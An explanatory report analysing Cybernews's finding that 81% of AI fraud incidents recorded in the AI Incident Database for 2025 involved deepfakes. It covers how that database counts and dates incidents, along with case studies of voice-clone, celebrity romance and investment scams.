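# The Cybernews finding that 81% of AI fraud incidents in 2025 involved deepfakes

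## What did Cybernews find?

In January 2026 Cybernews, an online publication about computer security, released an analysis of harmful events involving artificial intelligence (AI) during 2025. Its researchers took the 346 events that the AI Incident Database, a public register, listed for the year and sorted them by type. They classed 132 of the events as fraud and found deepfake impersonation in 107 of those, which gave the 81% in the headline.

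The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public, edited collection of events in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm. Its editors build it mainly from news reports, which is why Booth (2026) called it a "crowd-sourced repository of media reports" in TIME.

In the database, an incident is one numbered entry, which may cover one victim or thousands. A report is a single article or document that the editors attach to an incident. The figure of 346 is the number of incidents, so it doesn't show how many people lost money or how many articles journalists wrote.

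A deepfake is audio, video or an image made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. A voice clone is a deepfake that uses synthetic speech to imitate a particular person, such as the imitation of a daughter's voice that scammers used on a woman in Florida. Here, "AI fraud cases" means the 132 incidents that Cybernews classed as fraud, and "deepfake fraud cases" means the 107 of those that involved deepfake impersonation. An incident counts as AI fraud only if someone alleged that AI played a part and it was recorded in the database, so ordinary card theft and invoice forgery are excluded.

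These figures come from press reports of January 2026, not from Cybernews's own write-up. Two Indian technology outlets, Voice&Data and CIOL, had articles online by 21 and 22 January. Two British sites also published undated accounts: TechRound and Compare the Cloud, whose article was titled *81% of AI Fraud Cases in 2025 Relied on Deepfakes*. Voice&Data and TechRound gave the full set of counts. CIOL reported some of the data without naming Cybernews, and Compare the Cloud gave the percentage without any counts.

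### Who publishes Cybernews

Cybernews started in 2019 and belongs to Mediatech, a publishing company in Vilnius, Lithuania. Mediatech belongs to the business group Tesonet. Tesonet (2025) called Cybernews Mediatech's best-known project and said that Mediatech's platforms together had over 100 million readers and viewers in 2024. Mediatech's job advertisement *Artificial Intelligence Reporter (Cybernews)* describes the site as an independent outlet of investigative journalists, researchers and security experts.

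Much of the money comes from affiliate marketing, in which a publisher earns a commission when a reader follows a link from a review and buys the product. Tesonet's head of investments, Eglė Eidimtaitė, told LRT, the Lithuanian public broadcaster, that Mediatech had built "a large business" on this model. Eidimtaitė also listed Mediatech among Tesonet's companies, along with Nord Security and Surfshark, which both sell virtual private networks (VPNs, services that encrypt a customer's internet traffic). Nord Security also sells a password manager and identity theft protection.

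Zhadan (2026), in the Cybernews article *AI voice scam hits Italian bank for €95 million*, reported that fraudsters had imitated bank executives and a lawyer, and that about €36 million was still missing. The menu on the same page links to rankings of the best VPNs and antivirus programs. It also links to reviews of three Nord Security products (NordVPN, NordPass and the eSIM seller Saily) and of the web host Hostinger, in which Tesonet has a large stake.

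The group that owns Cybernews sells protection against online crime, so it could benefit from news of a wave of deepfake fraud. There is no sign that this interest skewed the count, and the 346 entries are public and few enough to recheck by hand. Any bias would most likely have come from deciding whether borderline events were fraud and whether they involved deepfakes. The database's own reporting supports the general direction of the result. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reviewed the entries that the editors added from November 2025 to January 2026 and found that impersonation for profit was the most common theme.

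### The counts and what they add up to

Cybernews found that 179 of the 346 incidents involved deepfakes, 132 involved fraud, and 107 involved both. It classified 37 incidents as violent or unsafe content. It also found that ChatGPT was named in 35 incidents, and Grok, Claude and Gemini in 11 each.

The press accounts did not include a table cross-tabulating fraud and deepfake incidents, but readers can work one out by subtraction. This reasonably assumes that the 179 deepfake incidents include all 107 deepfake fraud cases.

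| | Deepfake | No deepfake | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fraud | 107 | 25 | 132 |
| Not fraud | 72 | 142 | 214 |
| Total | 179 | 167 | 346 |

Of the 132 AI fraud incidents, 107 involved deepfakes, or 81%. Those 107 incidents made up 60% of the 179 deepfake incidents and 31% of all 346 AI incidents. Deepfakes were involved in 52% of all incidents (179 out of 346), so a reader who remembers 81% as the share of all AI incidents will be 29 points too high.

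Twenty-five fraud cases had no deepfake. The press accounts gave no examples, though a scam in which AI only wrote the messages would plausibly qualify. Another 72 incidents had a deepfake but no fraud. The National's *When AI goes wrong* (2025) described one from February 2025, in which a teenager in Palma de Mallorca allegedly made deepfake nudes of classmates. In total, 204 incidents involved fraud, a deepfake, or both (132 plus 179, less the 107 that involved both). The other 142, or 41% of the year's total, involved neither. No outlet stated that all 37 incidents of violent or unsafe content were among those 142, but even if they were, the press gave no category for the remaining 105.

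Among the 214 incidents that were not fraud (the bottom row of the table), 72, or 34%, involved a deepfake, compared with 81% of the fraud incidents. Deepfakes were thus about 2.4 times as common in the fraud cases. If the two labels were unrelated, about 68 incidents in the database would have carried both, but 107 did. Some of this link may come from the categories themselves, because Voice&Data described the 179 deepfake incidents as cases of synthetic voice, video or image impersonation, and many frauds involve impersonation with or without AI.

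The 81% figure represents 107 of 132 fraud cases, so each case is worth about three quarters of a percentage point. If ten of the 107 turned out not to involve deepfakes, the share would fall to 73%. It would take 42 such corrections to bring it below half. If a looser definition of fraud added 30 cases without deepfakes, the share would fall to 66%. It seems safe to say that most of the cases in this set involved deepfakes, but the exact figure depends on a few dozen judgement calls.

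The product names come from a separate count of all 346 incidents, not just the frauds. One incident can include mentions of several products, so the 68 mentions of the four chatbots come from between 35 and 68 incidents, or 10% to 20% of the total. Most incidents mentioned no product. The 35 that mentioned ChatGPT included copyright disputes in German courts and complaints about mental health, and no outlet reported how many, if any, of the 132 fraud cases mentioned it.

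### How the wording shifted

Press accounts give the same numbers but describe the role of deepfakes differently. Compare the Cloud wrote in its key findings that 81% of AI fraud cases "involved deepfake technology", but its headline used "relied on", as did TechRound. Voice&Data described the 107 cases as "driven by deepfake impersonation".

A fraud "involved" a deepfake if one appeared anywhere in the case. Suppose a scammer courts a victim by text message for six months and sends one fake video along the way. That fraud involved a deepfake, but it "relied on" one only if the victim would not have paid without it, and it was "driven by" one only if the deepfake was the main cause. To support either of these stronger claims, a researcher would have to work out what persuaded each victim, and short news stories often don't include that information. According to press accounts, Cybernews sorted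 incidents by type, which is easier. Its counts can support "involved", provided the underlying news reports were right that a deepfake was present.

Some statements in the coverage go beyond what the 81% figure could support, however it is worded. Voice&Data wrote that fraud linked to deepfakes accounted for "the bulk of financial losses", but none of the four outlets gave a total for losses, and one can't be worked out from a count of cases because the amounts vary too much. The woman in Florida lost $15,000 to the imitation of her daughter, and the Italian bank scam that Zhadan covered in 2026 came to €95 million, yet each would count as one incident.

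Compare the Cloud also called deepfakes the most common tool in AI-facilitated financial fraud, without limiting the claim to incidents in the database. The count would support this broader claim only if the frauds that journalists cover resembled the ones they don't. CIOL also overgeneralized when it called 346 the "global AI incident count". TechRound was more careful on this point and noted that the database draws on reported cases, so the real scale is probably larger.

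CIOL's article could also lead a quick reader to conclude that ChatGPT was the leading tool for deepfake fraud. It described fraudsters who used AI-generated "voice and text" to impersonate relatives and executives, and said in the next sentence that when a tool was named in an incident, it was most often ChatGPT. The published figures do not connect ChatGPT to deepfake fraud. Including text also stretches the idea of a deepfake beyond the audio, video and images that Voice&Data and TechRound described.

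Cybernews classed some of the 2025 incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) as fraud, and it classed about four in five of those as also involving deepfake impersonation.

### How Cybernews sorted the incidents

According to TechRound, Cybernews examined every entry for the year and grouped the entries by type. Because this was a full count and not a sample, the 81% has no sampling error. An incident could carry more than one label, and 107 of them carried two. Voice&Data added that the researchers identified the AI tools "where possible". TechRound reported Cybernews's explanation that few products were named because reports tend to describe what happened to people and not which system was behind it.

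None of the outlets gave the rules for labeling incidents, so it is unclear whether a failed attempt counted as fraud or whether there had to be a known victim. For example, a fake advertisement in which a politician recommends an investment scheme could count as fraud from the day it appears, or only once somebody has paid. It is also unclear what evidence the researchers required to label an incident a deepfake. A news report can contain a forensic finding, a police statement or a victim's own guess, which are very different kinds of evidence. The outlets also did not report whether people or software applied the labels, or whether a second reader checked them.

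A research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which classifies the same database, is more open about its procedure. MIT states that a language-model pipeline from the company Arcola AI classifies every incident using two named taxonomies, one of causes and one of domains of risk. The pipeline also assigns each incident a risk level under the European Union's AI Act and a rating on a severity scale covering 13 categories of harm. Readers who disagree with a label can look up the category it came from, such as "Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation". MIT's results also provide a rough check on Cybernews's count of deepfake incidents, which was 179 out of 346, or 52%. MIT attributes around half of reported incidents to systems built to generate video, voice or images. The two categories overlap heavily but are not the same, since a generated image need not impersonate anybody.

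An older count fits Cybernews's figure less well. In July 2025, The National reported that the database had recorded 190 deepfake incidents since 2014, or 17.2% of all entries, and that deepfakes had made up almost a third of each year's incidents since the start of 2023. Cybernews counted nearly as many, 179, in 2025 alone. Either deepfake incidents surged in the second half of the year, Cybernews defined the category more broadly, or both. A surge is plausible because the database was growing fast. Booth reported that it had already recorded more incidents in the ten months to October 2025 than in all of 2024. Nobody can work out how much of the gap comes from growth and how much from definition without Cybernews's rules.

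The phrase "in 2025" could refer to events that took place that year or to entries that the editors added that year. Press accounts used words such as "recorded" and "logged", which fit both meanings. Atherton listed 108 incident numbers that the editors had added between the start of November 2025 and the end of January 2026, and some of those events were much older, including one from 2020. If Cybernews went by the date of entry, its 346 incidents may therefore include older events. If it went by the date of the event, the total could still grow after the press reports came out, because a scam from December 2025 could enter the database in late January or later. A new count by event date would probably find more than 346 incidents, and the share of fraud involving deepfakes would probably no longer be exactly 81%.

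## How does the AI Incident Database count incidents?

Cybernews sorted 346 events that the editors of the AI Incident Database had already chosen, one submission at a time, under published rules. The Responsible AI Collaborative, an organization set up for the purpose, runs the database, which opened to the public in November 2020. The database is modeled on the registers of accidents and near misses that aviation authorities keep so that engineers can learn from them.

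That purpose affects the count. An engineer who wants to prevent a failure needs a clear example of it and learns little from the hundredth, but measuring how common the failure is requires all hundred. The database is therefore more useful for preventing failures than for measuring their frequency, and its editors warn researchers not to treat it as a complete census.

Computer scientists have never agreed on a definition of AI, so the database's editors don't use a fixed one. They accept or reject reports under a set of rules that grows with new cases, according to the AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident”*. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), co-written by the database's lead editor, Daniel Atherton, sets out the current rules. The guide dates from 1 October 2026, months after Cybernews made its count, so the editors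 may have handled some 2025 events a little differently. Atherton and McGregor describe it as an expansion of the original guide that keeps its core distinctions and writes down existing practice.

### From news story to numbered entry

Incident 1566 is a typical small fraud. A resident of Indore, India, reportedly lost 183,000 rupees (about $2,000) to someone who used an AI-generated voice to pose as a relative. The database dates the event to 27 November 2025.

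An entry in the database starts with a news story. A member of the public or an editor submits the story through a form on the site, giving its web address, title, author, publication date and full text, and a proposed date for the event. At this stage the story is a report, not yet an incident.

An editor then searches for an existing entry on the same event. If there is one, the editor attaches the story to it and the count stays the same. Otherwise the editor has to decide whether the event qualifies as an incident, which Atherton and McGregor define as an "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" in which an AI system played a part. They break the decision into five questions:

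- Did a specific event take place?
- Does the source identify an AI system, even if nobody knows the exact product?
- Did the AI help to cause the harm?
- Was there harm, or a credible near miss?
- Does at least one source support the essentials?

The database records alleged incidents. Editors check what a source claims and how well it supports the claim, but they don't investigate the event themselves, which is why many incident titles include "reportedly" or "purportedly".

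To judge causation, the editor asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. The AI need not be the main cause. A strict reading of this test would require the editor to judge whether the victim of a voice scam would have paid a human mimic anyway. On a loose reading, any scam with a cloned voice passes, because it would have run differently without the clone. Editors could hardly apply the strict reading to most fraud stories, so an entry is better evidence that a scam involved AI than that it relied on AI.

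A fraud can also count as an incident if nobody loses money. Atherton and McGregor tell editors that an incident may begin when a scammer uses deceptive material on a target, and they count it as near harm if a bank employee steps in before the victim transfers the money. Incident 1502 was one such attempt, in which scammers reportedly used live deepfake video to impersonate the chief executive of Veriff. Cybernews's 132 fraud cases may therefore include some in which nobody paid.

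The AI Incident Database classifies material about a danger with no specific event behind it as an "issue", a category separate from incidents. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed the category after such material had piled up in the review queue for two years. A survey that found thousands of people had received cloned-voice calls would normally count as an issue, because it describes a pattern without identifying the individual events. The rule makes sense for a register of events, but it excludes some of the best evidence about the scale of AI fraud from the incident count.

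Once an event qualifies, it gets a number, a title, a date and a description of about 500 characters. The editor then fills in four fields:

| Field | What it covers | What the rules suggest for the Indore fraud |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alleged developer | Who built the AI | A general class at most, unless the source names the company |
| Alleged deployer | Who used it | Scammers |
| Harmed or nearly harmed party | Who suffered | A class of victims, usually without the person's name |
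| Implicated systems | Which technology | Voice cloning, if the source establishes that the voice copied a particular person's |

Editors are not allowed to guess the developer from a system's style or market share, so an entry can clearly identify the victim but contain no information about the product.

The AI Incident Database adds later articles, lawsuits and official findings about an event to the event's existing entry as further reports. When *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) appeared, the database held more than 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports, or about four reports per incident.

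The risk labels from MIT's language-model pipeline come last, and they play no part in the decision to admit an event.

### What one entry stands for

Each entry adds one to the total, regardless of its size. Incident 1339 concerns one play school owner in Indore who lost 97,500 rupees (about $1,080) to a scam that purportedly used a cloned voice. Incident 1256 concerns investment advertisements used to defraud 5,000 people in Sweden. Incident 1486 covers a network of investment scams across 15,500 web domains.

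The editors have some discretion over whether to record related events as one incident or several. Atherton and McGregor allow a coordinated campaign to be a single incident when it involves the same people, tools and aims throughout. They prefer separate incidents when sources document distinct victims, dates or countries. They also allow an entry for the campaign and a linked entry for one notable event within it, so anyone who counts entries will count that event twice.

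Repeated events can also be classed as "variants". A variant is a separate event that involves the same AI system as a known incident and has substantially similar causes and harms. Editors don't open a new incident for a variant, so it doesn't raise the total.

This rule probably affects fraud differently from other kinds of incident. An editor can call two events variants only if the same system is known to be behind both, and Atherton and McGregor advise against the label when either system is unknown. Reports of deepfake scams seldom name the tool, so most of these scams can't be labelled variants of each other, however similar they look. In the batch of entries from November 2025 to January 2026, Atherton pointed to five separate incidents that used Elon Musk's likeness or name. The same batch has a single entry for at least 19 times that Waymo's self-driving cars reportedly passed stopped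 school buses.

Similar scams with unknown tools therefore tend to be spread over several entries, while repeated failures of one known product can share an entry. That would raise fraud's share of the total somewhat. But a single entry may cover thousands of defrauded people, so fraud's share of entries can also be lower than its share of victims. Nobody has published a count that corrects for either effect.

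### Two dates for every entry

Every incident has an event date, which the editors assign, and an entry date, which is when they created the record. The event date is the day of the harmful event, if the editors can find it. For a continuing harm, they use the day it began, and for a connected series, the date of the earliest event they can identify. If none of these is available, they use the date of a lawsuit, complaint or investigation, then the date of the first public report of the harm, and finally the publication date of the article they used to create the entry.

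These fallbacks can move an event from one year to another. A fraud from late 2024 would probably count toward 2025 if it was first reported in 2025 with no date for the payment. Some of the dates look like estimates. The database gives 1 January 2020 as the date of a case in which a man in Somerset lost £140,000 after seeing a deepfake of the consumer journalist Martin Lewis, which suggests that the editors knew little more than the year.

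The gap between the two dates can be long. The 108 entries that the editors added from November 2025 to January 2026, numbers 1254 to 1361, have event dates from 7 February 2020 to 24 January 2026. The oldest concerns deepfake videos of the politician Manoj Tiwari in the 2020 Delhi election, which entered the database almost six years later. By event date, the batch breaks down as follows:

| Year of event | Entries |
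| --- | --- |
| 2020 | 1 |
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 7 |
| 2025 | 82 |
| 2026 (January) | 13 |
| No date given | 1 |
| Total | 108 |

Of the 82 events from 2025, 33 happened before the three-month window opened in November. Together with the 12 events from earlier years, this means 45 entries, or 42% of the batch, were about events from before the window.

### Why Cybernews has 346 and Stanford has 362

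The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of AI by Stanford University's HAI institute, reports 362 incidents for 2025 from the same database, 16 more than Cybernews found. The 2024 figure was 233.

The database's totals can change because editors add some incidents late. Atherton wrote in May 2026 that much of the work on recent entries had involved events the editors had previously missed, especially those reported by news outlets outside the English-speaking world. Stanford HAI notes in a footnote that the numbers for earlier years keep changing and may not match the latest totals on the database's site.

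No one has documented when Cybernews or Stanford copied the data, or which of the two dates Cybernews used. Any explanation of this gap is therefore an inference, though the entry numbers allow a fairly good guess.

Stanford almost certainly counted by event date. Its chart begins in 2012, eight years before the database opened, when nobody could have entered anything.

Cybernews may also have counted by event date and copied the data in the first days of January 2026. Incident 1328 has an event date of 3 January, so the editors can't have created it before then. If they numbered entries in order, they added the 34 entries from 1328 to 1361 between that date and the end of the month. Seventeen of those have event dates in 2025, and adding them to Cybernews's 346 gives 363, one more than Stanford's total. Stanford's timing also fits, since its link for a different set of incident figures covers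 the period up to 2 February 2026.

The close match could still be a coincidence. Cybernews may have copied the data later in January, or counted incidents by entry date. Totals can also fall, because editors merge duplicate entries and may remove an entry if later reporting casts doubt on whether AI was involved.

The 2025 total has kept growing. In the batch from May to July 2026, Atherton listed 148 new entries. Among numbers 1471 to 1592 alone, 37 have event dates in 2025. The Indore fraud is one of them, so Cybernews could not have included it. Adding these 37 would bring Stanford's count of 362 to about 400.

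The 37 late additions also provide a small test of the 81% figure. Atherton put nine of them in a group for scams, impersonation and fraud. Judging by their titles, eight of the nine involved an AI imitation of a real person. If Cybernews had included all nine and labeled them that way, it would have counted 115 deepfake cases out of 141 fraud cases, or 82%. Late additions have made the total of 346 out of date, but this batch would barely change the deepfake share.

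### Did incidents rise?

According to Stanford HAI, the number of recorded incidents stayed below 100 a year until 2022, and rose 55% from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. The 55% figure may understate the growth in recorded incidents. If Stanford copied the data in early 2026, the database's editors had had more than a year to find missed events from 2024, but only about a month for 2025.

It is harder to say how much of the rise reflects more harm. Atherton told Booth that it partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI. Journalists cover only some harmful events, and people submit only some of that coverage to the database. If newspapers take more interest in AI scams, the count can rise while the number of scams stays the same.

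The counts also depend on what the editors choose to research. While following coverage of Kosovo's 2026 election, Atherton decided to search back through the local press and collect earlier cases that had received little or no attention abroad. As a result, at least 15 of the 148 entries from May to July 2026 concern Kosovo. Atherton warned that such clusters partly reflect what the editors researched in a period and should not be read as a measure of how often harm occurred in a country.

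The pace of additions has picked up sharply. Atherton gave the range of numbers for August to October 2025, and later roundups and the database's homepage supply the rest:

| Period | Incident numbers | Entries added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August to October 2025 | 1153–1253 | 101 |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 1254–1361 | 108 |
| February to April 2026 | 1362–1470 | 109 |
| May to July 2026 | 1471–1618 | 148 |
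| August to early November 2026 | 1619–1814 | About 196 |

The last row is approximate because it uses the highest incident number visible on the homepage, where the newest reports were from 8 November. It also covers about a week more than the other rows. Counting from incident 1328, the editors have added roughly 490 entries in 2026 so far, well above Stanford's total for all of 2025. But not all of these entries describe 2026 events. Of the 122 entries numbered 1471 to 1592, only 72 have event dates in 2026.

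A much larger register, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, points in the same direction. It is run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body made up mostly of rich countries, and uses software to collect events from news in many languages. Stanford HAI reported that the monitor reached 435 incidents in January 2026, with a six-month average of 326 a month. That January count was higher than the total Stanford found in the AI Incident Database for all of 2025. The difference is at least partly because the AI Incident Database uses human editors, who apply a stricter test of AI involvement and work more slowly. By mid-November 2026 the OECD listed about 19,051 events, including hazards as well as incidents.

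The agreement between the two registers is weaker evidence than it may seem, because both depend heavily on the news and more reporting on AI will push both counts up. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even as they seem to get more media attention. The falling share doesn't show that the harms are stable, since coverage of other AI topics, such as product launches and share prices, may be growing faster than coverage of harms.

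### Which kinds of incident grew

Booth, using MIT's classification, reported that incidents of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025. Reports of malicious actors, meaning people who use AI to do harm, had risen eightfold since 2022, and scams and disinformation made up much of that rise. These differences are some evidence that wider interest in AI doesn't fully explain the growth in recorded incidents, since wider interest alone would probably have made every type more common in the record.

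Booth also reported that total incidents grew 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. Given Stanford's count of 233 for 2024, that implies about 104 incidents in 2022 and a rise of roughly three and a half times by 2025. Malicious use therefore grew more than twice as fast as the total. A general increase in attention to AI can't account for this difference, though journalists may have become especially interested in scams, which would explain part of it.

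An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* attributed 57% of 2025 incidents to malicious actors, compared with 35% across the whole database. Of the 426 malicious-actor incidents in the database, 329 (77%) were classified as fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. If those 426 were 35% of the total, this version covered about 1,200 incidents. The database probably passed that number in autumn 2025, in which case the 57% does not cover the full year. The current tracker's summary has no equivalent percentage for 2025, but the MIT AI Risk Repository finds that the fraud category's share rose every year from 2021 to 2025.

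These figures fit reasonably well with Cybernews's. If 77% of the malicious incidents in 2025 were also fraud, scams or manipulation, that category would make up about 44% of the year's incidents, compared with the 38% that Cybernews classed as fraud. MIT's figure should be somewhat higher because its category includes manipulation, which doesn't always involve money.

The reliability of the breakdown depends on the language model that classified the incidents. The model has to choose a single risk domain for each incident, although a fake video of a politician selling investments could reasonably belong under either misinformation or malicious use. To check the labels, the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared eight language models' classifications of ten incidents with answers agreed on by two expert reviewers, who had first classified the incidents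 independently. The eight models included Claude Sonnet 4, which the tracker was using at the time.

Most models agreed with the experts' joint answers on the broad risk domain, the label behind the 57%, about as often as the experts had agreed with each other. The models did much worse on risk levels under the European Union's AI Act, where four of the eight scored below chance. After the team rewrote the instructions, one model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached the human level on all five sets of labels. But the team tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents it had used to improve them, which tends to inflate the scores.

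Ten incidents are too few to establish an error rate. Changing one answer moves the agreement on domains by ten percentage points, and only two of the incidents were from the malicious-actor domain. The MIT AI Risk Repository team plans a larger study and for now asks readers to treat the trends as indicative. A fair number of wrong labels would not erase an eightfold rise, unless the model's errors had changed over the years. The 57% share is much more sensitive to wrong labels. If the model had wrongly put one in ten of all 2025 incidents under malicious actors, with no errors in the other direction, the true share would be 47%.

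## What happened in the fraud cases?

Three scams recur among the fraud entries for 2025. A relative seems to call about an emergency and needs money within hours, a celebrity seems to fall in love with a fan, or a famous person seems to recommend an investment. Criminals ran all three scams long before they had AI tools, and the 2025 cases mostly follow the same scripts with a synthetic voice or face added.

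Investment offers are by far the most common type of fraud case. Judging by the titles Atherton listed, about 14 of the 82 events from 2025 that the editors added between November 2025 and January 2026 were investment offers that purportedly used a deepfake, and two were romance scams. None was a family emergency call, though the previous batch included at least one.

### A daughter's voice on the phone

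On Wednesday 9 July 2025, Sharon Brightwell of Dover, Florida, answered a call from what looked like her daughter's number. A sobbing young woman said she had been texting while driving and had hit a pregnant woman, and that the police had taken her phone. "I know my daughter's cry," Brightwell later told the television station WFLA, according to the AI Incident Database's *Hillsborough woman conned out of $15K after AI clones daughter’s voice* (2025).

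A man then came on the line and introduced himself as the daughter's attorney. He said the police were holding her and bail would cost $15,000 in cash. He told Brightwell not to tell the bank what the money was for, saying that could affect her daughter's credit. Brightwell withdrew the money, put it in a box as he had instructed, and gave it to a driver who came to the house.

The story made it harder for Brightwell to check whether it was true. There was little point in calling her daughter's phone if the police had it, and a bank clerk who didn't know about the bail could not suggest calling the jail. Because Brightwell paid in cash, the bank had no transfer to reverse.

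The scammers soon called again and said that the unborn child had died and that the family would not sue if Brightwell paid another $30,000. Her grandson had been with her the whole time and was just as frightened, according to The Independent's *Woman conned out of $15K after AI clones daughter’s voice*. He realized it was a scam when his mother texted him on her lunch break. A family friend then got the real daughter on the phone with Brightwell, who did not pay the $30,000.

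The family reported the crime to the county sheriff and started an online appeal to recover the money, which was part of the couple's retirement savings. FOX 13's *Dover woman loses $15K after scammers used artificial intelligence to impersonate daughter* noted that detectives had opened an investigation but had not publicly confirmed that the callers used AI. The AI Incident Database's entry for the case, *Incident 1217*, has only the WFLA report attached, so someone who reads just the entry and its source won't learn that detectives had not publicly confirmed the use of AI.

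Brightwell's interview with FOX 13 differs from the WFLA report in small ways. In the interview, the man was a public defender, and the daughter explained why she was calling from a different number. If the daughter's own number did appear on the screen, the scammers must also have faked the caller ID, which doesn't require AI.

### A film star in love

A woman in Cambridgeshire, England, had recently lost her husband of 50 years and joined some celebrity fan pages on social media when someone posing as the American actor Jason Momoa messaged her. They wrote to each other for weeks, and the conversation turned romantic.

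The scammer sent his victim a picture of a house in Hawaii that he said he was building for the two of them. He told her that his money was in his film projects, so he needed hers to finish the house. She gave him more than £500,000, including the money from the sale of her home, and ended up with nowhere to live.

This account comes from a police warning that Willingham Parish Council's *E-Cops Bulletin* (2025) carried on 2 October. The police mentioned messages and a picture of a house, but not video or AI. Press versions mention videos. LADbible's *British widow conned out of £500,000 by AI Jason Momoa* reported that AI-generated videos had convinced the widow that she and the actor would be together, and that the scammer broke off contact once she had paid.

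The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1285* follows press reports and includes the videos. It dates the case to 29 November 2025, but police had already described the case by 2 October, so the fraud must have happened earlier.

The widow lost more than 50 times as much as the average romance fraud victim. North Yorkshire Police (2026) cited national figures of 10,784 romance fraud reports in a year and an average loss of £9,500 per victim.

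Other victims lost less to much the same story:

- A grandmother in Newcastle paid £80,000 to another false Momoa, LADbible reported. She first sent money for flights so that he could visit, then for presents for his daughter, and later for a marriage certificate that would supposedly help him keep his house.
- Abigail Ruvalcaba, in the United States, lost over $80,000 after she received deepfake videos of the soap opera actor Steve Burton. The scammer told her that Burton had lost his home in the Los Angeles wildfires, and she paid with prepaid cards, cash and bitcoin, according to LADbible.
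- David Cruz, a retired first responder in Port Richey, Florida, lost $47,000 to "Bonnie Fleck", who was no celebrity and said she needed funds for work in Australia. Q105 (2025) reported that her video chats were computer-generated, that police traced the scam to Nigeria, and that Cruz still owed his bank $22,000.

In each case, the supposed lover claimed to need money because of a temporary problem, and new problems could justify more payments. A scam that continues this way takes time, so other people may notice it. According to *Cambridgeshire Police stop scam victim selling home to 'marry' actor* (McGachy, 2026), a woman in Cambridge tried to sell her home in April 2026 so that she could move to the United States and marry the actor Jay Harrington. Her estate agents suspected a scam and called the police, who intervened.

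### A car from Elon Musk

George Hendricks, a 69-year-old who lives in Leesburg, Florida, commented in a Facebook group that claimed to give away cars from Elon Musk. He then got a Facebook message congratulating him on winning $100,000 and a new car, and the scammers asked him to continue the conversation on WhatsApp.

There they sent him a video in which Musk seemed to speak to him personally. It began "My good friend Mr. George" and promised that he would receive his package, according to The Independent's *Florida man says his wife ‘wants a divorce’ after he lost $45,000*. But Hendricks had to pay $7,500 in cash for shipping to get the car.

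After Hendricks paid, the scammers offered him an investment that would supposedly turn $10,000 into $120,000. When he told them he had doubts, they sent another video, in which a deepfake of Musk swore never to take advantage of him and asked for his complete trust.

Hendricks exchanged hundreds of messages with the scammers. He emptied bank accounts, maxed out his credit cards and sent nearly $37,000 more, which brought the total to almost $45,000. When neither the car nor the money came, he filed a report with the Leesburg police. He could also lose his home, and he said in ClickOrlando's *Elon Musk giveaway scheme steals $45,000 from Florida couple* (2025) that his wife of 39 years wanted a divorce because of the scam.

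The scammers combined two old frauds, advance-fee fraud and investment fraud. In an advance-fee fraud, the victim pays a small sum to release a much larger one, such as a prize. Here the small sum was the shipping charge, and when Hendricks paid it, the scammers learned that he believed them and could raise cash. The investment offer then gave him a reason to keep paying.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1306* dates the case to 15 December 2025, when ClickOrlando published its article. Hendricks must have made his payments before that.

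### How the investment scams usually work

Most victims of investment scams see an advertisement and never join a giveaway group. Atherton described the 2025 entries as repeated variations on one playbook, in which a public figure seems to endorse a product or platform, the endorsement spreads on social networks, and people who respond enter a "funnel" that ends in a money transfer.

The deepfakes usually imitate someone well known in the country they target. The 2025 entries include Thai news presenters, Greece's finance minister, the prime minister of Malta and the president of Cyprus, though Musk appears in several countries. Atherton thinks a fake only has to be plausible long enough to get someone to act on it, which can be a few seconds in an advertisement.

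*Investment fraud*, a guide from Konsumentverket, the Swedish Consumer Agency, describes advertisements that show an interview with a celebrity who has supposedly made a lot of money quickly with some new method. Viewers who leave their contact details get an offer to invest. They start with a few thousand kronor (a few hundred dollars), and the scammers repeatedly press them to deposit more. After the money has gone, the scammers may offer to help recover it.

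People do much of the work in these frauds. European police broke up a network that had laundered more than €700 million from fake cryptocurrency investments. The network found its victims partly through deepfake videos of celebrities, politicians and news outlets, according to Hackread's *Police Dismantle EUR 700 Million Crypto Scam That Used Deepfakes*.

Coinlive's *Europol Breaks Open A €700M Crypto Fraud Network That Hid Behind Deepfakes* reported that the network's websites showed customers dashboards with invented profits, while trained callers pressed them to deposit more. On 27 October 2025, police arrested nine suspects in Cyprus, Germany and Spain. They seized luxury watches, other goods, and about €1.5 million in cash, cryptocurrency and bank balances, roughly 0.2% of the amount laundered.

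A smaller operation in the country of Georgia took $35 million from thousands of savers. It also used deepfake celebrity videos, along with invented news reports, according to the OECD's *Georgia-Based AI Deepfake Scam Defrauds €33 Million* (2025).

Some of these operations last for years and keep changing the face in the advertisement. Atherton traced one group of scams, called Quantum AI, back to around 2020. The editors are turning Incident 1236 into a hub for reports about it. They also gave a separate entry, Incident 1207, to a Quantum AI scam that used the Irish politician Heather Humphreys, so a count of entries includes that scam twice.

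### Half a billion kronor from Swedish savers

In Sweden, scammers used the names and faces of people whom small investors followed for advice, including the financial journalist Gabriel Mellqvist and the investor Günter Mårder. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1256* describes purportedly AI-generated advertisements on Meta's platforms, with fabricated videos and profiles. Radio Sweden called the advertisements deepfakes in *Thousands of small savers in Sweden conned out of millions* (2025), a summary held in the database.

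At least 5,000 people lost about 500 million kronor ($52.5 million), an average of about 100,000 kronor ($10,500) per person. The AI Incident Database's copy of a Swedish news item, *Savers are being deceived* (2025), attributes the two totals to Sweden's Financial Supervisory Authority.

The scammers ran a "pump and dump", in which fraudsters buy shares in a small company cheaply, persuade many others to buy, and sell once the price has risen. The price then collapses and the other buyers lose money. A fraud expert at the Nordic bank Nordea said the fraud is "nothing new", but social media now lets scammers use well-known people's faces to carry it out.

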